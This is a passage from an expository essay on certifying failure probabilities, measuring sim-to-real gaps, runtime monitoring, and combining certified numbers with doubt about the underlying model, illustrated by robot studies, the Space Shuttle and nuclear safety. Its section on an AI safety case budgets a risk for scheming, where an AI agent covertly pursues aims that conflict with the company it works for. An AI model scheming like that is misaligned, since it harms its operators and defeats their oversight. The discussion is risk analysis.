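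The result is still well below the true 0.995% because the method assumes the worst only about what the engineer left unspecified. The worst prior has to respect her stated 50%, even though the real p is above one in a million. If she had stated 90%, the result would have been 0.14%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out such worst cases explicitly for software that fails with the same probability on every run, independently of earlier runs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption of independent tests, which matters because 100,000 very similar tests may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

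### Measuring the distance from simulator to hardware

Engineers can also measure how hardware differs from a simulator long before the hardware fails. In conformance testing, they give a model and a real system the same inputs and compare the results. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines closeness in both time and space. Suppose a warehouse robot is always within 5 centimetres of a point that its simulated twin occupies at most 0.2 seconds earlier or later. If the simulated path stays more than 5 centimetres from every shelf, the real robot misses the shelves too. For a gate that closes behind the robot, the simulated run also needs 0.2 seconds of extra margin. Testers search for inputs that make the two systems diverge, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

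Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between simulation and reality, used it to certify a controller, and then tested the controller on hardware. The hardware was a set of small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They modelled both kinds of robot as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns.

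They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next state was from the model's prediction.

(2) They took the largest error as the gap. With 600 measurements on the wheeled robots, they could say with 95% confidence that the gap covers at least 99.5% of such errors. With 100 measurements on the quadruped, that share was 97%. Both percentages follow from the rule of three, since 3/600 is 0.5% and 3/100 is 3%.

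(3) They added random disturbances to the model, up to the size of the gap, and searched for a controller that steered around obstacles to a goal in this widened model. Again by the rule of three, 300 successful simulated runs support a failure probability of at most 1%.

(4) They ran the chosen controllers on the robots, with no further tuning.

| Robot | Gap measurements | Certified failure probability in the widened model | Failures on hardware | Upper limit from the hardware runs alone |
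|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 600 | 1% | 0 in 40 runs | 7.2% |
| Quadruped | 100 | 1% | 0 in 10 runs | 26% |

All confidence levels in the table are 95%. The hardware results are consistent with the certificates, but they would very probably have been the same if the real failure probability had been 1% or 0.1%. A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

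The 1% also isn't proven for the hardware. The gap covers 99.5% of single steps, and a run lasts up to 200 steps, so the coupling argument guarantees only a 37% probability (0.995²⁰⁰) that the wheeled robot stays within the gap for the whole run. For the quadruped, the figure is 0.2%. Akella and colleagues also took their measurements at random positions and commands, while a controller chooses its own. They claim only that a controller that does well in the widened model should be likely to do well on the robot, which is a reasonable reading of their evidence.

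A controller that allows for the gap between a model and the system can still fail if engineers measured that gap without noise. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple model of a wheeled robot with a detailed, noisy simulator. A controller that allowed for a gap measured as if the simulator had no noise collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. A controller that allowed for the gap measured with noise had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper reports a 95.95% guarantee, but that figure is the confidence that the gap estimate is right. The guarantee covers the average path, which can miss an obstacle that some individual paths hit. The tests used no hardware, so the gap between the simulator and a real robot remains unmeasured.

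Verifying the controller on its own doesn't measure the gap either. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation controller and report that it transferred successfully to a physical robot. They also computed a safety rate, the share of tested states in which bounded sensor noise cannot push the controller's command outside a safety margin. Their controller had a rate of 99.1% and collided in 1.7% of simulated runs. A controller trained without safety constraints had a similar rate, 98.4%, but collided in 15% of its runs. The rate measures only the neural network's outputs, so it can stay high even when the robot's wheels slip.

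### Using simulators without trusting them

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a robot's failure probability from simulated runs and shows how to make the bound tolerate a stated amount of difference between simulation and reality. Engineers still have to choose that amount, and the guarantee may not hold if the real difference is larger.

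Paired trials provide data on a simulator's error, which otherwise has to be assumed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a method that runs the same situation in simulation and on hardware a small number of times, and uses the differences to correct a large batch of simulated results. For example, if 4% of 10,000 simulated runs fail, and 100 paired runs produce three more failures on hardware than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 7%. The number of paired runs limits the precision of the correction. If 100 pairs agree perfectly, the rate of disagreement could still be 3%, so 100 pairs are too few to establish a failure probability of 0.1%.

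*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a way that keeps the guarantee valid however inaccurate they are. For every candidate value of the real failure rate, an imaginary gambler bets against it before each hardware trial, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. A candidate is ruled out when the gambler has multiplied the starting stake by 20, which happens to the correct value with probability at most 5%. The simulators affect only the size of the bets, so good ones help rule out wrong candidates sooner and bad ones waste trials. In tests that included a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the resulting intervals were on average about half as wide as those of competing methods, and about a third narrower when there were at most 30 trials. With a deliberately biased set of simulators, the average reduction in width fell to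 23%, and it varied so much that some intervals must have become wider.

### Tests that run while the system runs

The same betting argument lets a monitor check a world model during use. An ordinary 95% test is valid only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A monitor that repeated it after every step would eventually reject even a correct model. A test that is valid at every stopping time avoids this, so the monitor can check after each step and act immediately.

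Before each observation, the monitor has the probabilities that the world model and a rival model assign to the possible outcomes. Afterwards, it multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by the rival's probability for what happened divided by the world model's. If the world model is right, the score never rises on average, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, however long the system runs. If the score reaches 100, the monitor raises an alarm and a backup controller takes over.

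In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) keep a trusted baseline controller in charge of the real system until a controller trained in simulation passes a test. The test reweights recorded runs of the baseline, so the new controller doesn't act during it. If the baseline brakes half the time in some state and the new controller would always brake, the runs in which the baseline braked count double and the others count for nothing. This gives an upper bound on the new controller's average cost, which might measure collisions. The new controller takes over once the bound falls below a fixed limit.

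Developers can submit any number of candidates, so the tests have to share one allowance for error. The simplest version splits a 5% allowance into 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on. The probability that any unsafe controller ever takes over is then at most 5%, provided that the baseline is safe and the reweighting factors stay below a known limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that take longer to pass or never do, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

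The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the recorded runs, so it does not cover later changes in that environment. Bounding rare harms also takes as much data as before. If none of the n recorded runs contains any cost, the best bound such a test can give at 95% confidence is 3/n times the largest possible reweighted cost. With costs of at most 1 and weights of up to 10, showing that the average cost is at most 0.001 takes at least 30,000 runs with no cost.

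### Common errors show first

The earlier example of the machine with a temperature sensor shows which errors a monitor will catch. Theory A was right about failures but slightly wrong about the sensor, while theory B's only error was putting the failure rate at a tenth of its true value.

Suppose the engineer uses theory A as her world model, and the monitor's rival has the correct probabilities. The sensor gives evidence at every step, and the score reaches 100 after fewer than 5,000 steps on average, or about five runs of the machine. The resulting alarm correctly signals an error in theory A, but that error is harmless.

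If she uses theory B, the sensor readings don't affect the score. Each failure multiplies it by ten, and each step without one lowers it by about nine parts in a million. Two failures can bring it only to just under 100, so the alarm needs at least a third. In about half of cases the score has fallen too far by then, and the alarm needs a fourth failure or more. The alarm takes about 400,000 steps on average, roughly 80 times as long as under theory A. In practice the monitor would also have to split its bets among several rivals, which delays both alarms. If a failure means a crashed aircraft, this monitor offers no protection, because it needs at least three crashes to raise the alarm.

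Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. A long record without alarms is evidence that the model is right about things that happen often.

A monitor is more useful when failures have common warning signs. If bearings overheat for hours before they break, and the model predicts their temperature, a wrong prediction shows up while there is still time to stop. Delgrange proposes a similar check for agents that learn as they operate. The agent would keep estimating how reliable its world model is where it operates. When the safety margin became too small, the verifier would reject risky policy changes or send the agent to collect more data. This is a research agenda without results so far, and it depends on the danger being visible in data the agent can collect safely.

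### The Space Shuttle

A few industries have estimated the probability of disaster and then operated for long enough to compare the estimate with what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger (1986) that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

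NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The probability of two or more losses would have been 39% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, but 135 flights are too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 30.

The risk also fell over time, which the average does not show. Around the end of the programme, NASA analysts reassessed the earlier flights using what they had since learned. They estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last.

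The managers' figure was mainly an input error, because no calculation from flight data supported it. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and that careful selection of parts might bring it below 1 in 100. A NASA official objected that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

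Challenger also exposed an error in model structure. Each booster joint had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. Pressure at ignition could bend the joint and unseat the backup just when the first seal was failing, so the two failures were not independent. NASA recognised this in 1982, when it stopped classifying the joint as redundant, but it kept flying. Columbia broke up because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch, a hazard that analysts had greatly underestimated. The retrospective figures are higher than the old ones partly because they incorporate lessons from the accidents.

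### Nuclear core damage

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, used a detailed model built from fault trees and similar diagrams to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long, so at that rate we should expect about one meltdown. Cores have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

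How much this counts against the estimate depends on whether we count accidents or melted cores. With one accident expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five cores, and the probability of five or more independent meltdowns would be only 0.4%. Counting accidents is the fairer statistical test, because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, but the number of cores matters to someone who wants to know how many reactors will be lost. The comparison is also loose, since the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different from both.

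The designers of the Fukushima plant worked from a wrong input, allowing for a tsunami of 5.7 metres when the one that came was about 14 metres. There was also an error of structure, since analysts had usually assessed one reactor at a time and the flood disabled backup generators at several reactors together. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had included small leaks and operator mistakes, so the problem was more with its numbers, especially those for human behaviour. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had already concluded in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study's stated uncertainty was much too small.

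Because meltdowns are so rare, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also studies precursors, which are incidents that went part of the way to an accident. Precursors happen often enough to correct many of the model's failure rates within years instead of centuries. But the commission's analysts still rely on the model to calculate how likely each incident was to end in core damage.

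## What a decision-maker may conclude from the number

Tests and operating records reduce the doubt about a world model but rarely remove it. Whoever decides whether to run a system therefore has a certified number and some remaining doubt about the model behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining the two. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for the number is sound. Then

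P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. For a certificate, this probability is at most δ.

Suppose that δ is one in a million. The decision-maker has 99% credence that the model is good enough for δ to hold in the world, and she expects a 1% failure probability if it isn't. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

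or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the certified figure. If a better proof lowers δ to one in a billion, the total falls by only 1%. If more evidence for the model raises her credence to 99.9%, the total falls to about 1 in 90,000.

When a model puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the model tends to raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point while accepting that, for risks in general, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With a figure that low, practically all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

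The argument behind a failure probability is sound only if its background theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. A machine-checked proof deals almost entirely with the calculations. This is useful, because Ord and colleagues think people may well make a mistake in one simple calculation in 1,000. They discuss a safety analysis for an American collider that took about 30 steps to limit the probability of one kind of catastrophe to two in a billion per year. But the flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found was in the model, which ignored that people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By then the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit, one in a trillion per year, happened to be even lower.

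### Uses within one model

Certificates can help to rank two designs under one model if the bounds are tight. With loose bounds, designs with certified failure probabilities of 0.5% and 1% might have real ones of 0.4% and 0.01%, which reverses their order. If the model gives exact probabilities, the coupling argument shows that the two designs rank the same way in the world as in the model whenever the gap between their probabilities in the model is more than 2nε.

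A larger error in the model can reverse which of two machines appears safer. Suppose one machine relies on the two redundant sensors from the earlier example, and another has a single expensive sensor with its own battery, which fails once in 100,000 steps from all causes. A model that treats the paired sensors as independent gives the first machine a 0.1% risk over 1,000 steps and the second a 1% risk. Because the paired sensors share a power supply, the first machine's actual risk is 9.6%, nearly ten times the second's.

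The order reverses because the error affects only one of the designs. Two machines that both used the paired sensors but ran different software would share the error, so it would probably not change their order.

An engineer can also use a certificate to find which assumption matters most, by changing one at a time and recomputing, even if the number is wrong. For the paired sensors, a shared cause raises the risk far more than a doubled failure rate does, so she should focus her testing on shared causes. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a similar ranking for doubts about a whole safety argument, based on how much each doubt would lower confidence, how likely it is to prove justified and how much work it would take to resolve. Either method covers only weaknesses that someone has thought of.

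The operator can also turn the proof's assumptions into operating limits. The proof for the warehouse robot assumes that workers move no faster than 2 metres per second, so the operator can ban running and stop the robot when a sensor detects anyone moving faster. The world model then has to be accurate only within those limits, as long as the operator can tell when the system leaves them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers supply such conditions of use with their models, as makers of railway and car components do.

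A limit on exposure helps even when the model is wrong. If the operator has to review the 1,000-step machine after every 100 runs, the certificate implies at most 0.1 expected failures before the first review. The real figure is about one, which is ten times higher, but the operator can still learn from a small number of failures.

### Uses that need a number about the world

A societal threshold, such as a limit on expected deaths per year, applies to what happens in the world, so a certified number alone is not enough to show that a system meets it. If each failure of the 1,000-step machine killed one person, 1,000 runs a year would cause about ten deaths, while its certificate implies one. A regulator needs both terms of the formula to compare a system with the threshold.

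Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to illustrate how hard it can be to show that a risk is acceptable when the safety argument itself may be flawed. A disaster that destroyed the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total probability of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought 1 in 10,000 was generous to the argument and saw no grounds for assuming a figure as low as 0.15%. The limit was illustrative and gave no weight to future generations. They concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word, though they noted that its three separate lines of argument made it much stronger than any one of them.

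The least reliable use of a certified failure probability is to compare it with one certified under a different model. Suppose one supplier certifies that its warehouse robot injures someone with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per day, under a model in which workers sometimes run. A competitor certifies at most 1 in 1,000,000 per day, under a model in which workers always walk. The second robot may be no safer, because its certificate doesn't account for running workers. If buyers choose the lowest number, suppliers gain by leaving hazards out of their models. For a fair comparison, each supplier would have to certify its robot under both models, for the same specification and time horizon, with proofs of similar tightness.

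### Credence, frequency or a step in an argument

A Bayesian decision-maker can treat the total of 1 in 10,000 as a credence and act on it as she would on known odds. The 99% and the 1% are judgements, but she has to decide somehow, and leaving them out would mean assuming that the model is certainly right.

A frequentist, who uses the word "probability" only for long-run rates, may refuse to use the total. *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2012) examines a US Geological Survey model that gave a 0.7 ± 0.1 chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030. The chapter argues that standard interpretations of probability do not apply to this figure and calls both the estimate and its margin of error shaky. A frequentist could accept δ for the 1,000-step machine after enough runs had confirmed the model, because the machine's run can be repeated,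 unlike the Bay Area's next few decades. But she would regard a guessed failure rate for a wrong model as made up.

The blog post *What is probability?* argues that probability is a mathematical concept, like a line in geometry. It treats bets and long-run frequencies as imperfect real-world examples of probability rather than definitions of it, just as the edge of a straight piece of metal is an imperfect example of a line. On this view, δ is a probability, but engineers need data to determine whether it describes the machine well enough.

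The disagreement matters less when there is a good test record. If the machine completes 300 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure probability at 95% confidence, whether or not the world model is right. A frequentist can use this limit by itself. A Bayesian can use it as a rough guide to the failure probability given that the model is wrong, which is otherwise the hardest number in the formula to justify. Both uses require the conditions of use to match those of the test.

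Safety engineers often treat the number as one step in a longer argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A certificate can support one claim in that argument, but other evidence has to show that the world model is adequate.

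Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish the probability given in a safety case from the confidence it deserves. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right about sun 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than tomorrow's weather. They treat belief in the system's safety as a function of both quantities, but don't specify the function. Ord and colleagues' formula is one such function, provided that someone also estimates the probability of failure if the argument is wrong.

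### Dividing a risk budget

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drafted a safety case that shows where doubt about the model could enter. In it, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work near people. The main claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million.

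| Source of harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

To justify adding the limits, the case assigns every harmful scenario to exactly one branch, according to its main cause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody has tested this rule on scenarios with mixed causes. The danger is that a scenario will be left out of every branch. If an agent's mistake gives a malicious employee a way in, for example, each team may assume that the other's branch covers it. Counting a scenario twice would be harmless, because it only makes the total too high.

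The three limits use up the entire budget, leaving no allowance for the argument itself being wrong. Suppose RobotCorp had a proof that limited the probability of harm from scheming to 1 in 40,000 under some model of the agent and its surroundings. With 99% credence in the model and a 1% probability of harm if it is wrong, the total probability of harm from scheming would be about 1 in 8,000. That is five times the limit for scheming and more than the budget for the whole case.

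The company could reserve part of the branch's limit for the risk that the model is wrong. If the proof certified a failure probability of at most 1 in 80,000, half of the limit would remain for this risk. With a 1% probability of harm if the model is wrong, the chance of a wrong model could be at most 1 in 800. Alternatively, the company could add a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model, such as a mechanical limit on the robot's speed. If this reduced the probability of harm under a wrong model from 1% to 0.125%, the company could tolerate a 1% chance that the model is wrong.

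Such high credence is difficult to justify. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined part of a case about cyberattacks, in which the conclusion depended on seven judgements. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each judgement, because seven 0.7% chances of error add up to about 5%. They expected this to be extremely difficult for any of the seven. If harm has a 1% probability when the argument fails, a 5% chance of failure adds 1 in 2,000 to the probability of harm, which is five times RobotCorp's whole budget.

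A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two arguments that rely on the same world model are not independent in this way, because an error in the model could undermine both.

The RobotCorp case is a draft meant to inform a decision about further funding, not deployment. Its open problems include the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target and of any assessment of confidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. A certificate could encourage this, since a proof checker's approval looks conclusive. Feakins and colleagues want engineers to maintain a safety case from early development until the system is retired, which would give the engineers regular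 occasions to revise the share for model doubt.

### Doubt about the doubt

The 99% credence in the model is itself a judgement, not calculated from any model. If the decision-maker builds a second model to calculate it, she can doubt that model too, and so on without end. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

They reply by applying the objection to their own paper. In one of their examples, their method raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

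One round of doubt therefore has little effect, but the effect could grow large over many rounds. Suppose each round adds a 1% chance that the previous judgement was worthless and should be replaced with 50% doubt about the model. An initial doubt of 1% becomes 1.5% after one round and 32% after 100. A Bayesian can answer that these rounds are unnecessary if the decision-maker's 99% confidence in the model already reflects everything she knows, including how often she has misjudged models before. If she finds doubts of 0.1% and 1.9% equally plausible, they average 1%, and the total risk is the same as before, as long as the failure probability under a wrong model is the same in both cases.

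A decision-maker who doesn't trust any single figure can use bounds. She might put the chance that the model is wrong between 0.1% and 5%, and the probability of failure if it is wrong between 0.1% and 10%. With a certified failure probability of one in a million, the total failure probability lies between about two in a million and 0.5%. She can accept the system if her limit is 1% and reject it if her limit is one in a million. If her limit falls between the two bounds, she needs better evidence.

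She can also work backwards from the limit to find how much doubt would change her decision. If q is the chance that the model is wrong and h the failure probability in that case, the total stays within a limit L when

q ≤ (L − δ) / (h − δ).

For a δ of one in a million, this gives the following results.

| Limit on total risk | Largest acceptable q if h is 1% | Largest acceptable q if failure is certain |
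|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |

In the first row, the decision-maker only has to judge whether the chance of a wrong model is below 10%, assuming h is 1%. Many engineers could defend that judgement for a well-tested machine. Hardly anyone could defend the judgement required in the last row, so the certificate should carry little weight in that case.

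Precaution matters most when the harm is irreversible. An operator who stops using a type of machine after its second failure loses at most two machines, however wrong the model was. An irreversible catastrophe may come without an earlier failure to learn from, so it makes sense to act on the upper end of the range. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that decisions about systems without a track record should aim to increase understanding, for example through gradual deployment. Gradual deployment works only if the early stages can't cause the full harm.

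Ord and colleagues answer the objection that precaution might forbid everything, since nobody can rule out a tiny chance of disaster from any action. They argue that if there is no plausible mechanism, as with dropping a pencil, not acting is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection in the case of AI by arguing that the probabilities of disaster people claim are far from tiny. It also argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

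### What an accurate certificate would say

For the 1,000-step machine, suppose that the engineer has seen 100,000 test steps without a failure and has 90% credence in her model. An accurate certificate could read:

Under model M, the machine fails within a run of 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.1%. M assumes that the probability of failure at each step is at most one in a million, whatever has happened before. A proof checker has verified the calculation but not M. Our evidence for M is the record of similar machines and 100,000 test steps without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test alone supports a failure probability of at most 3% per run. If the true probability per step is higher than one in a million by ε, the 0.1% limit rises by 1,000 × ε, so at one in 100,000 per step it becomes 1% per run. This certificate applies only to the version of the machine that we tested, under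 the conditions of the test. Under M, two or more failures in the first 100 runs would have a probability below 0.5%, so we recommend taking the machine out of use if this happens. We have 90% credence that M is adequate and expect a failure probability of about 1% per run if it is not, which gives an overall estimate of about 0.2% per run.

The machine's real failure probability is 0.995% per run, so the 0.1% and 0.2% figures are both too low. The 3% limit from the test holds, and so does the 1% limit for a machine that fails once in 100,000 steps.
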